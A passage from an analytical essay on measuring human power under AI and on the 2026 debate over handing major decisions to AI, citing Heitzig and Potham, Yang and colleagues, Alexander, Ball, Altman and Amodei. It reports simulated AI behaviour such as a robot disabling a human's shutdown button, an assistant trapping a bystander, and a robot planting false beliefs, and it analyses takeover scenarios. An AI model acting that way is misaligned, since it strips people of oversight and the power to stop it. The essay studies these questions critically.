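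The exponent ζ, set to 2 here, lowers measured power when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2 × 1² = 2, or one bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with a different prize on each side of each coin, has a 50% chance of getting any prize she aims for, so X = 4 × 0.5² = 1, or zero bits.

V depends on what people would actually do, so their mistakes lower it. The AI models them as acting partly from habit and partly by choosing, imperfectly, what seems to serve their goal. More options therefore increase a person's power only up to (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how accurately the person chooses. When β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options, and the person picks the right one 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they pick the right one only 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits of power, although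 their empowerment would be 6.6 bits.

V also depends on what others do. The AI assumes that each person has fixed expectations about other people, such as that they will drive on the right, and it averages over the goals those people might have. It also assumes that people expect the worst behavior from the AI that its promises allow, which gives it a reason to make promises. If the AI offers two unlabelled buttons, the user can only guess, so X = 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and she has minus one bit of power. If it labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a careful user has one bit.

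The AI never tries to work out which goal someone has. Heitzig and Potham think such guesses are too unreliable, because preferences change and behaviour doesn't reveal them fully. Counting every possible goal avoids the guess, but it means treating all goals alike. Heitzig and Potham (2026) have since proved that only particular formulas, with a limited range of parameters, have certain desirable properties. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, one of these properties is that relabelling the goals makes no difference.

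The economist Amartya Sen objected to this property in similar measures of freedom in the early 1990s, arguing that three options a person finds dreadful would count for as much as three she would love. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the goals, so a choice among 1,000 shades of paint is worth about ten bits, while a choice of whether to emigrate is worth one.

### Ten people with thirty bits

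To score a whole population, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's X:

U = −(Σ_h X_h^(−ξ))^η

U is the score at one moment. It is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. The sum now runs over people. ξ (xi) sets how heavily the score penalises inequality between people, and η (eta), which is above 1, sets how heavily it penalises power that is uneven over time. The paper uses ξ = 1 and, in its simulation, η = 1.1. The AI then tries to maximise the total of U over time, but "softly", meaning that it usually but not always takes the highest-scoring action. This should limit the damage if the measure has missed something.

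The following two societies of ten people have the same total power.

| | Equal society | Unequal society |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within reach | 8 for each person | 2³⁰ for one person, 1 for each of the others |
| Total power | 10 × 3 = 30 bits | 30 + 9 × 0 = 30 bits |
| Sum of 1/X | 10 × 1/8 = 1.25 | Just over 9 |
| U | −1.28 | −11.2 |

The powerful person's billion outcomes add almost nothing to the sum, and a billion more would barely improve the score. Giving each of the other nine a single yes-or-no choice would halve the sum to 4.5. By this measure, the unequal society is as bad as one in which each of the ten people has about 0.15 bits.

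Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice. Reducing someone from two outcomes to one raises the sum by a half. Anyone else with at least two outcomes contributes at most a half to the sum, so no gain to one such person can make up for the loss.

However, gains to many people can together outweigh one person's loss of their last choice. If nine people each go from 8 outcomes to 16, the sum falls by 9/16, which is more than the 1/2 it rises when one person loses their last choice. If 8 billion people each went from 20 bits to 21, their gains would outweigh about 7,600 other people losing their last choices.

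The measure doesn't always favour an equal split of resources either. Heitzig and Potham consider a case in which someone with m units of a resource gets m² bits of power, and there is one unit to divide between two people. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, and their 1/X terms add up to 1.68. Giving everything to one person lowers the sum to 1.5, so the AI would choose that split.

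Another choice is how much less weight the AI gives to later power. At a discount of 1% a year, people's power in 500 years would count for less than 1% as much as their power today. Such discounting fits poorly with Altman's claim that people should "always" be in control.

### Robots in small worlds

Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small grid with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. The human wanted to reach a particular square, but the robot didn't know which. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour even when the robot doesn't know the person's goal. The experiment didn't test how the formula handles inequality, which would need at least two people.

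*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a second person. In its simulations, a user and a bystander walked around a 5×5 grid to reach their own goals, while an assistant moved boxes that could block them. One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random, with 100 layouts in each row.

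| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander without being programmed to. In some layouts it stayed on the bystander's goal, and in others it left him trapped in a corner because freeing him did nothing for the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze him so often because it treated his movements as noise. The other version assumed from the start that he would move at random, so it had less reason to stop him.

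Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping the user alone had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. A plain sum is also the same for our two societies of ten, so an assistant serving many people might still disempower some of them. Heitzig and Potham's formula is meant to prevent this, but Yang and colleagues didn't use it.

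### Power that depends on the AI

A person's score includes everything she could do with the AI's help, so a higher score can leave her less able to stop the AI. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, she can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1% chance of pressing its "destroy" button whenever the button works. The robot then keeps the button disabled, however well she could manage alone. If the chance is only 0.1%, the robot enables the button as long as she could still reach at least about 92 goals without help. It usually leaves a pause button working, but might disable even that if it estimates that its help is very useful to her, which would give her more power by the measure but no way to stop the robot.

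Philip Pettit's conditions for control point to the same problem. The AI calculates what people can achieve given its own planned behaviour, so the measure gives full weight to options that people have only because the AI is benevolent.

Heitzig and Potham mention a possible remedy, making the AI assume that it might one day start acting at random or even against people's power. Consider an AI that can either run a town's services itself or teach the residents to run them. If it runs them, each resident can reach 64 goals, but only one if the AI fails. If it teaches them, each can reach 32 whether or not it fails. An AI that assumes it will never fail runs the services itself, because 1/64 is less than 1/32. If it assumes it will fail with probability p, it compares p + (1 − p)/64 with 1/32, and teaching is better once p is above 1/63, or about 1.6%. This is a sensible reason to maintain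 people's skills, although whoever sets p decides how independent the residents will be.

### What people can do together

Everyone can have plenty of options even when the group can't reach an outcome that all its members prefer. The hundred business owners who handed their companies to AI faced this problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, because each owner was better off handing over their company no matter what the others did.

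In one example, each of the ten people in the equal society has a workshop beside a lake, where they can complete any one of eight projects. Dumping the waste in the lake saves a person £1,000 but does £300 of damage to each of the ten, including the dumper. Each person therefore gains £700 by dumping, but when all ten do it, each saves £1,000 and suffers £3,000 of damage. If a new contract law let them bind one another to keep the lake clean, they would all sign such a contract, and as a group they could do something they couldn't do before.

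Each person's measured power stays at 3 bits. We could add "a clean lake" as a ninth possible goal, but the AI treats people's goals as independent and equally likely. If people with other goals keep dumping, someone who wants a clean lake gets one only if the other nine want it too, and the AI puts the chance of that at 1 in 9⁹, or about 1 in 387 million. The contract is valuable because they all want the same thing, and the AI cannot take this into account.

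An agreement can even make the score worse. If the ten people agree to ban the four dirtiest projects, each person drops from 3 bits to 2, and the sum of 1/X doubles to 2.5. The ozone treaty likewise took away its members' option to keep making CFCs, yet it increased humanity's control.

Heitzig and Potham could answer that their AI takes long-term power into account. If a filthy lake would eventually close the workshops, the AI would count the lost options and try to prevent that loss. This reply is fair when failing to cooperate eventually reduces individuals' options. But another of their examples shows that the AI might prevent the loss without helping people decide together. In this example, two people can each cooperate or defect, and their chances of achieving their goals are as follows:

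| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 75% | 33% |
| I defect | 100% | 17% |

It is better to cooperate with someone who is going to defect, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The robot gets its best score by making each person falsely believe that the other will defect, so that both cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for causing such false beliefs. Even if people's beliefs were accurate, the robot would still choose the joint outcome.

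One could instead apply the measure to groups by asking which goals a group would achieve if its members shared them. This resembles Ingham's account of popular control through many overlapping majorities. The result depends on whether "would achieve" refers to what the members could do or what they would in fact do. The ten people could always have kept the lake clean, since nothing stopped each of them from paying for disposal. But they would have done so only with the contract, so a measure of effective control has to account for their incentives.

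Groups also have to be weighed against each other, because a rule that lets any six of the ten people decide gives those six more power and the other four less. Ten people can form 1,023 groups, and the formula for individuals doesn't determine which groups should count.

### A threshold on a graded scale

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, grade losses of control instead of amounts of power. They use two scales: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. In 130 publications they found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They sort such events into three degrees:

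- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

The line between the first two is at $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. The upper line marks existential catastrophe, and its position on their graph is only illustrative. They use the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so in practice the two scales are the same. They accept that economic damage may not be a perfect stand-in for either.

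Estimated damage is a poor stand-in for loss of control. If an AI permanently took over a country's government and ran the economy well, there might be no damage to estimate. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is too uncertain. Heitzig and Potham's score could register such a takeover, but only if the AI left people able to achieve fewer goals.

Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, which is a problem for any single score. When our equal society becomes the unequal one, nine people lose three bits each and one person gains 27, so whether control has been lost depends on whose control we mean. The level matters too. If citizens lose the power to dismiss their government, which is one yes-or-no choice, and gain five independent yes-or-no choices about their shopping, each has a net gain of four bits.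 Heitzig and Potham discuss giving some goals more weight than others, which would help, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

These are reasons to compare situations rather than set thresholds, but a score lets gains to some people offset losses to others, as in the case of the 7,600 people who lost their last choice. A rule that the AI may never push anyone below one bit would forbid that trade. By itself, the rule would be far too weak, because even a prisoner who can choose between tea and coffee has one bit. It would let the AI take someone from 30 bits to one, whereas the graded score gets worse at every step.

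The better argument for a threshold is that people who lose enough power may be unable to win it back. A society in which everyone has two bits and can change the rules may be safer than one in which everyone has five and can't. The point past which people can't regain power isn't arbitrary, as $1.4 billion partly is, but we can't locate it from the number of bits people have today. A threshold would be more useful if it protected particular powers, such as the power to dismiss whoever is in charge or to switch off a system and manage without it.

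## The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some AI researchers and writers favour an eventual handover, a deliberate transfer of major decisions about society from humans to AI systems, once people have good reason to trust the AI. Humanity would give up the power to dismiss whoever is in charge, or to switch off a system and manage without it, a power most people would want to keep. The argument over a handover ran through 2026, and by November it had drawn in the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

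In March, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, distinguished trusting AIs that could betray us from letting them make decisions. A museum trusts its night guards, who have the keys and could rob it, but the guards don't choose the exhibitions. Humanity could likewise depend on AI soldiers and programmers that it couldn't stop, and still give them all their orders.

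This kind of trust may become unavoidable. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that this monitoring may work less well as models do more computation without showing it.

Kokotajlo's distinction is useful, but refusing to let AIs decide protects people less than it seems to. If the guards can rob the museum whenever they like, the director stays in charge only because the guards choose to obey. Pettit holds that control requires influence that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, so by his standard humanity would lose control as soon as it had to trust the AIs, even if it still made every decision.

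*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July, lays out a plan in which humanity hands over control to AIs in 2040, after a long slowdown in AI development. Teslo calls it the most concrete account of handover, but objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. She also doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI is benevolent.

A slowdown would help with that doubt, though perhaps not enough. If an AI makes 1,000 major decisions without betraying anyone, that shows with 95% confidence only that it betrays people in fewer than about 0.3% of decisions. At a rate of 0.3%, a betrayal is more likely than not within another 231 decisions, and a permanent handover involves far more than that. The calculation also holds only if the AI behaves the same way once nobody can stop it, which no test beforehand can fully check.

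### Alexander's defence of handover

In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) complains that critics confuse handover with successionism, the belief that AIs should replace humans or override their interests. He opposes successionism and defines handover as the view that human interests come first and that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well.

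He thinks this sounds wrong to people because they see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life and want one of their own at the top. For a liberal, he says, the state is more like a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. We will let robots collect the rubbish if they do it better than humans, and he argues that we should also automate legislating if robot legislators keep order better. He applies the same reasoning to presidents, whom he regards as only another kind of public servant.

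Alexander sets out five arrangements, from weakest to strongest. The weakest, which he calls Kemalist AI, addresses the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe in "AI-Enabled Coups". Alexander argues that once AI can replace workers and soldiers, a small group could seize power and perhaps keep it forever. Giving everyone an equal share of civilian AI wouldn't solve this, because someone has to command the army, and a president who does can stage a coup at any time.

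The name presumably alludes to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. On that model, humans would still hold elections, set taxes and pass ordinary laws. The AI would decide only whether somebody was overthrowing the constitution and, if so, stop them.

It is hard to say whether humans should be able to reverse that one decision. If a president can dismiss the guardian, a tyrant can too, but if nobody can, its mistakes are permanent. Turkish officers overthrew an elected government in 1960, saying it had violated the constitution, and the prime minister was hanged the following year. One compromise would let voters dismiss the guardian by a two-thirds majority in each of two referendums held five years apart. A would-be tyrant would then have to win or fake both votes while the guardian was still watching him.

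Alexander calls the strongest arrangement "God". As Teslo quotes him, once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. They could prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This prompt reserves no decisions for humans and gives them no way to take any back. The AI might choose to leave people many decisions, or to return power if they asked, but it would not have to. Teslo tentatively believes that Alexander favours this arrangement.

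The comparison with rubbish collection fits an AI government that voters can dismiss, which lies between these extremes. A city can sack its rubbish collectors, human or robot, and it decides how much to spend on them. A president is a public servant partly because the public can remove him. The public could automate his job and keep that power, but would give it up under the "God" arrangement.

The analogy has another weakness. People largely agree on what clean streets look like, so they can tell whether robots do the job better. But legislators also decide whose interests give way when people want incompatible things, and there may be no agreed standard for doing that better. For example, Alexander lists redistribution among the services, and two equally competent AIs could disagree about how much the rich should pay toward hospital care for the poor.

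### Teslo, Ball and Altman against handover

Teslo opposes handover for reasons beyond the lack of consent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in a civilisation whose direction we no longer decided, and she sees no satisfying answer to how people would stay useful to one another.

Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she wrote this. Someone at a large AI company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everybody dying. This is one anonymous conversation, and Teslo says that being close to a technology doesn't make people good at predicting its effects. But it shows that some people expect a handover without wanting one.

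Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, calls this attitude the "silent consensus." In an October lecture at Harvard, he said people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

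The published version, Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, explains where the sense of inevitability comes from. If a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any human competitor, even one assisted by AI, its human managers only slow it down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happens across the world economy, humans lose their leading role in commerce, and markets may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in which nobody plans the result. Ball adds that people who expect this result may stop looking for an alternative.

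He gives one reason to doubt that it is inevitable. Someone who held this view five or ten years ago, if told what today's AI can do, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. This is fair evidence that such people misjudge the speed of change, but weaker evidence about where the change leads. Employment is also a poor measure of control, because people can keep their jobs while following an AI's instructions.

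Ball concedes that he may be wrong. If autonomous companies start to outcompete human ones, he says, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the same lecture, says that in that case Ball would limit the power of AI systems, restrict information about them to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalise the industry. He would rely on agreements and incentives, because a ban might drive development underground, as it did with drugs. The article calls the likely result a government-run monopoly.

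That may be unfair to Ball, but it identifies a real difficulty. Restricting AI to a trusted few would keep humans in charge of machines, but it would also put those few in charge of everyone else. Altman raised this danger in September. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he described two catastrophes to avoid: humanity losing control of the future to AI, which he called "unacceptable", and extraordinary power in too few hands.

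Altman has since gone further. The Tribune reports that he opposes leaving humans to do whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward, and that he says the need to keep control should ultimately constrain AI progress. Business Today reports that he and Brockman also reject a gradual handover to AI, whether accidental or intentional.

OpenAI has an interest in this position because it sells AI that takes over people's work, and it gains if customers and governments believe a rival wants AI to take over more than that. Ball says he speaks only for himself, but OpenAI published his essay on its own website. Altman's principle would be more convincing if he named a profitable kind of delegation that it forbids. For example, a board that accepts every recommendation from its AI has handed over the company, but the company would presumably remain an OpenAI customer.

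One OpenAI employee, who posts under the name roon, sounds less sure than some colleagues that people can refuse handover. roon wrote that opposing it is easy in principle, but that organisations end up bringing the machine future about faster and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal.

### What Anthropic's leaders want

On 25 November, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives outside Anthropic were pushing back against the view, common inside the company, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* recounts that Axios also mentioned an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

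Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that he had consistently written that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. He accepts that AI will automate tasks, even most of them, but opposes letting it govern.

The evidence against Amodei is thin. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, checked Amodei's public statements and found them consistent with the denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the story's reference to "top AI executives" is largely a line from OpenAI. He also says that surrendering "some" decision-making power means little, since he does it himself whenever an AI writes code for him. The slide seems to date from 2023, and he doubts that it had full corporate approval. Its wording is also ambiguous, since it could mean a god that rules a utopia or one that somebody keeps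 in a box. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed the silent consensus.

However, these statements can't show what Anthropic's staff believe in private. Amodei, too, has an interest in distinguishing tasks from government, because the distinction lets his company sell the automation of almost any task.

That line is also hard to locate. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI to draft the budget. In the first year, officials change a third of it. After ten years of good budgets, they change nothing, and parliament passes each draft without amendment. The AI still only drafts documents, yet it now decides how the country spends its money. As with the loan reviewer, the test of whether it governs is whether the officials would still notice a bad budget and could still reject it.

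*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a truly democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all. Amodei has already made that decision, so the public can only influence how people use the AI. He has said representative governments might contribute to the constitution that guides Claude, but not yet, because legislatures are too slow. When a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he might accept oversight or joint governance by "the right combination of governments", which would take years to arrange. He reasons that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. That is a good reason, but Anthropic makes the decisions until such a combination exists.

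### Whether there is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz thinks that the companies know handover is unwanted and have nothing better to offer. As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. In his view, executives who promise something democratic are hoping to think of a plan later with the help of wiser AIs.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed one of these alternatives. As Mowshowitz describes it, humans would use AI to monitor AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. Barak accepts that this won't work on the present path. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

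Ball's example shows why human control might be unstable. Suppose a company run entirely by AI grows by 10% a year, while one that waits for human approval grows by 7%. If they start at the same size, the first is twice as large after 25 years and about 16 times as large after a century. A law requiring every company to wait for approval would remove the difference only if countries agreed to apply it almost everywhere.

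Not building superintelligence needs the same kind of agreement, because any country that broke it might gain a decisive lead. Mowshowitz's exception may still be easier to enforce, because inspectors can look for the enormous data centres that training has required so far. They would have much more trouble finding out whether a manager who approves an AI's plan has thought about it.

Even if human control can't last, that alone is no reason to end it early. People can refuse a handover this year and accept one next year, but they can't undo an irrevocable one. A defender of handover therefore has to show that waiting is likely to end in something worse than a benevolent AI government, such as a dictator with an AI army. Alexander argues that it is, because those defending freedom would have to win every time, while a would-be dictator needs to win only once. But a similar problem applies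 to an AI that nobody can remove, since it would always have to stay benevolent.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because people can lose power in more than one way. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Roughly, people suffer domination when someone else has unchecked power over them, incapacitation when they become less able to do things, and disenfranchisement when they lose their say in collective decisions. The table applies these definitions to three possible arrangements.

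| | AI that only guards the constitution | AI government that voters can dismiss | AI with a free hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | If nobody can dismiss it | If it could ignore a dismissal | Yes |
| Incapacitation | Unlikely | Possible, if people lose skills | Possible, if people lose skills |
| Disenfranchisement | On one question | Partial: voters choose the government but not its decisions | Complete |

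A benevolent AI that is free to act on its own judgment might cure diseases, make people rich, and let each of them do far more than they can today, so it needn't incapacitate anyone. Alexander's argument that the state exists to help individuals fulfil their goals is therefore a good answer to the fear of incapacitation.

The AI's benevolence doesn't address the fear of disenfranchisement, because people would no longer decide how to arrange the world, however happy they were with the result. It also doesn't prevent domination, since people would still depend on the AI's goodwill.

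How much it matters if people lose their say to AI depends on why they want it. If they want it only as a means to good government, an AI that reliably governs better makes it unnecessary. But a say also protects people if they are wrong about the AI, and some people value deciding for its own sake. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, mentions Alexander's prompt alongside much smaller examples, such as a friend who had an AI optimise a run through a video game. The friend had never attempted such a run, and within a couple of days he had a world record without learning how to do the run himself. That might suit someone who only wanted the record, but it would not help someone who wanted to be good at the game.

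### Choosing to give up control

Suppose that humanity understands all this and freely votes to hand over every major decision to AI permanently. Chin and colleagues define control as including the ability to set and reset goals. The vote uses that ability, and nobody has it afterwards, so choosing a handover can both exercise control and end it.

This still leaves the question of whether people should be free to make such a choice. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, writing that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." He reasoned that we usually leave people alone out of respect for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it in one act.

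One objection to Mill's argument is that people often make irrevocable choices, such as having children, donating a kidney or being sterilised, and a liberal state lets them. But someone who donates a kidney can still decide where to live and what to do the next day. Mill's argument is about giving up the power to choose in general, so it applies fully to the "God" arrangement and hardly at all to an AI that only guards the constitution.

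Another objection is that slavery is bad for slaves, while a benevolent handover would be good for people. Mill's principle doesn't depend on how the master behaves, though his example is surely persuasive partly because we know how masters behaved. Someone who thinks liberty matters only because it makes people happier could allow the sale if the happiness were certain, but they would need far more evidence than 1,000 good decisions.

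Defenders of handover might also argue that humanity has no better option. Teslo's acquaintance compared rule by AI with everybody dying, and anyone would choose rule by AI over death. But a choice made under such a threat is weak evidence of free consent, especially if the people recommending AI rule helped create the threat. Teslo told *The New York Times* that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If outsiders can still stop them, humanity still has an option besides AI rule and death.

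In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart clarified a similar puzzle about the British Parliament by distinguishing two kinds of power. A parliament with continuing power can make any law except one that binds its successors. A parliament with self-embracing power can also limit itself for ever. Either kind is coherent, but no parliament can have both. If people must "always" be in control, as Altman says, their power is continuing, and no generation may vote for a permanent handover. If they may vote for one, their power is self-embracing, and "always" is false. Altman's sentence is coherent on either reading, but anyone who uses it has to choose which kind of power they mean.

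### The argument from self-binding

The best case for allowing an irrevocable choice is that people sometimes gain control by restricting themselves. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders until they had passed. Constitutions may work similarly. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. This removes one option from German voters to protect their ability to make other choices.

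An AI that only prevented coups would be a restriction like the one Ulysses accepted when he had himself tied to the mast, since it would block one outcome to keep elections meaningful. The comparison fails for the "God" arrangement. Ulysses chose his own destination, knew what the danger was, and was freed a few minutes later. A person who asked the crew to tie him up forever and sail wherever they thought best would not be steering in any sense.

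Even the German clause may not be permanent. The constitution ceases to apply once the German people freely adopt another, though lawyers dispute whether that would allow them to abandon democracy. The judges who enforce the clause serve for twelve years, and politicians elect their successors. An AI guardian would need something comparable, or its first interpretation of the constitution would be final.

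Jon Elster, who had made the comparison with Ulysses famous, became more doubtful about it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He pointed out that people who write constitutions often want to bind others. Anyone who handed humanity's decisions to AI would likewise bind everyone else, whereas Ulysses bound only himself.

### Who could consent for everyone

If 90% of eight billion people voted for a handover, they would be deciding for 800 million who had refused. In Mill's example, the man who sells himself into slavery gives up only his own freedom. The losers of an ordinary election have a reason to accept the result, because they can try again in a few years. A permanent handover removes that reason, so a majority that is good enough for electing a government isn't obviously good enough here.

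Requiring unanimity would make a handover impossible, since somebody will always refuse. Those who object could instead live outside the arrangement, perhaps in their own territory. But the AI would govern the air, the oceans and every military force around them, so their independence would last only as long as the AI allowed it. Even this limited independence would be better than none, and a benevolent AI would probably respect it.

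Some people alive now might be able to vote on appointing the AI, but many others couldn't, and neither could people not yet born, whatever standing they ought to have. A child born in mid-2023 would be 16 on the first day of 2040, too young to vote in most countries. A century later, hardly anyone living under the AI would have had a say in appointing it.

Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years, and he concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Under that rule, a handover in 2040 would expire in 2059 unless people renewed it.

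Alexander could fairly reply that nobody alive consented to their country's constitution either, and that refusing a handover also commits future people to an outcome they didn't choose, perhaps a world where dictators have AI armies. But people who inherit a bad constitution can amend it, which they could not do with an irrevocable handover.

### Whether a right to revoke would last

Much of the case against handover would disappear if people could end it, so a sensible defender would offer a right to revoke it. But such a right is hard to keep effective. In March 1933, the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it for four years. The vote was hardly free, since the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding and Nazi stormtroopers were in the building. The time limit didn't help either, because by 1937 parliament contained no opposition and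 renewed the law.

The problem is worse for AI on Alexander's own premises. He argues that workers and soldiers keep politicians honest, and that AI will replace them. If he is right, they couldn't force an AI government to leave either. The AI would have to step down voluntarily, perhaps by ordering its own army to obey somebody else. An aligned AI would do so if people changed their minds about it, but the right to revoke its power would be useless if they had been wrong to trust it.

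Protecting people in that case too would require a way to end the arrangement that the AI doesn't control. Humans could keep command of some of the army or the power supply, or rely on a second AI from an independent developer, though the two AIs might make the same mistakes or cooperate. People would also have to notice that something was wrong while getting much of their information from the AI they were judging. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to governments how much of their AI development they have automated. That would at least show how much work people would have to take back.

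People would also need to know how to govern. Voters who want to dismiss an AI that has made every budget for forty years may reasonably fear what comes next. Jefferson's rule would help if it involved more than a vote. Humans could take back one ministry at a time and run each for a full year in every nineteen. They would probably run it worse than the AI, and some people would suffer. A public unwilling to accept that harm from one ministry is unlikely to accept it from the whole government, whatever its legal rights.
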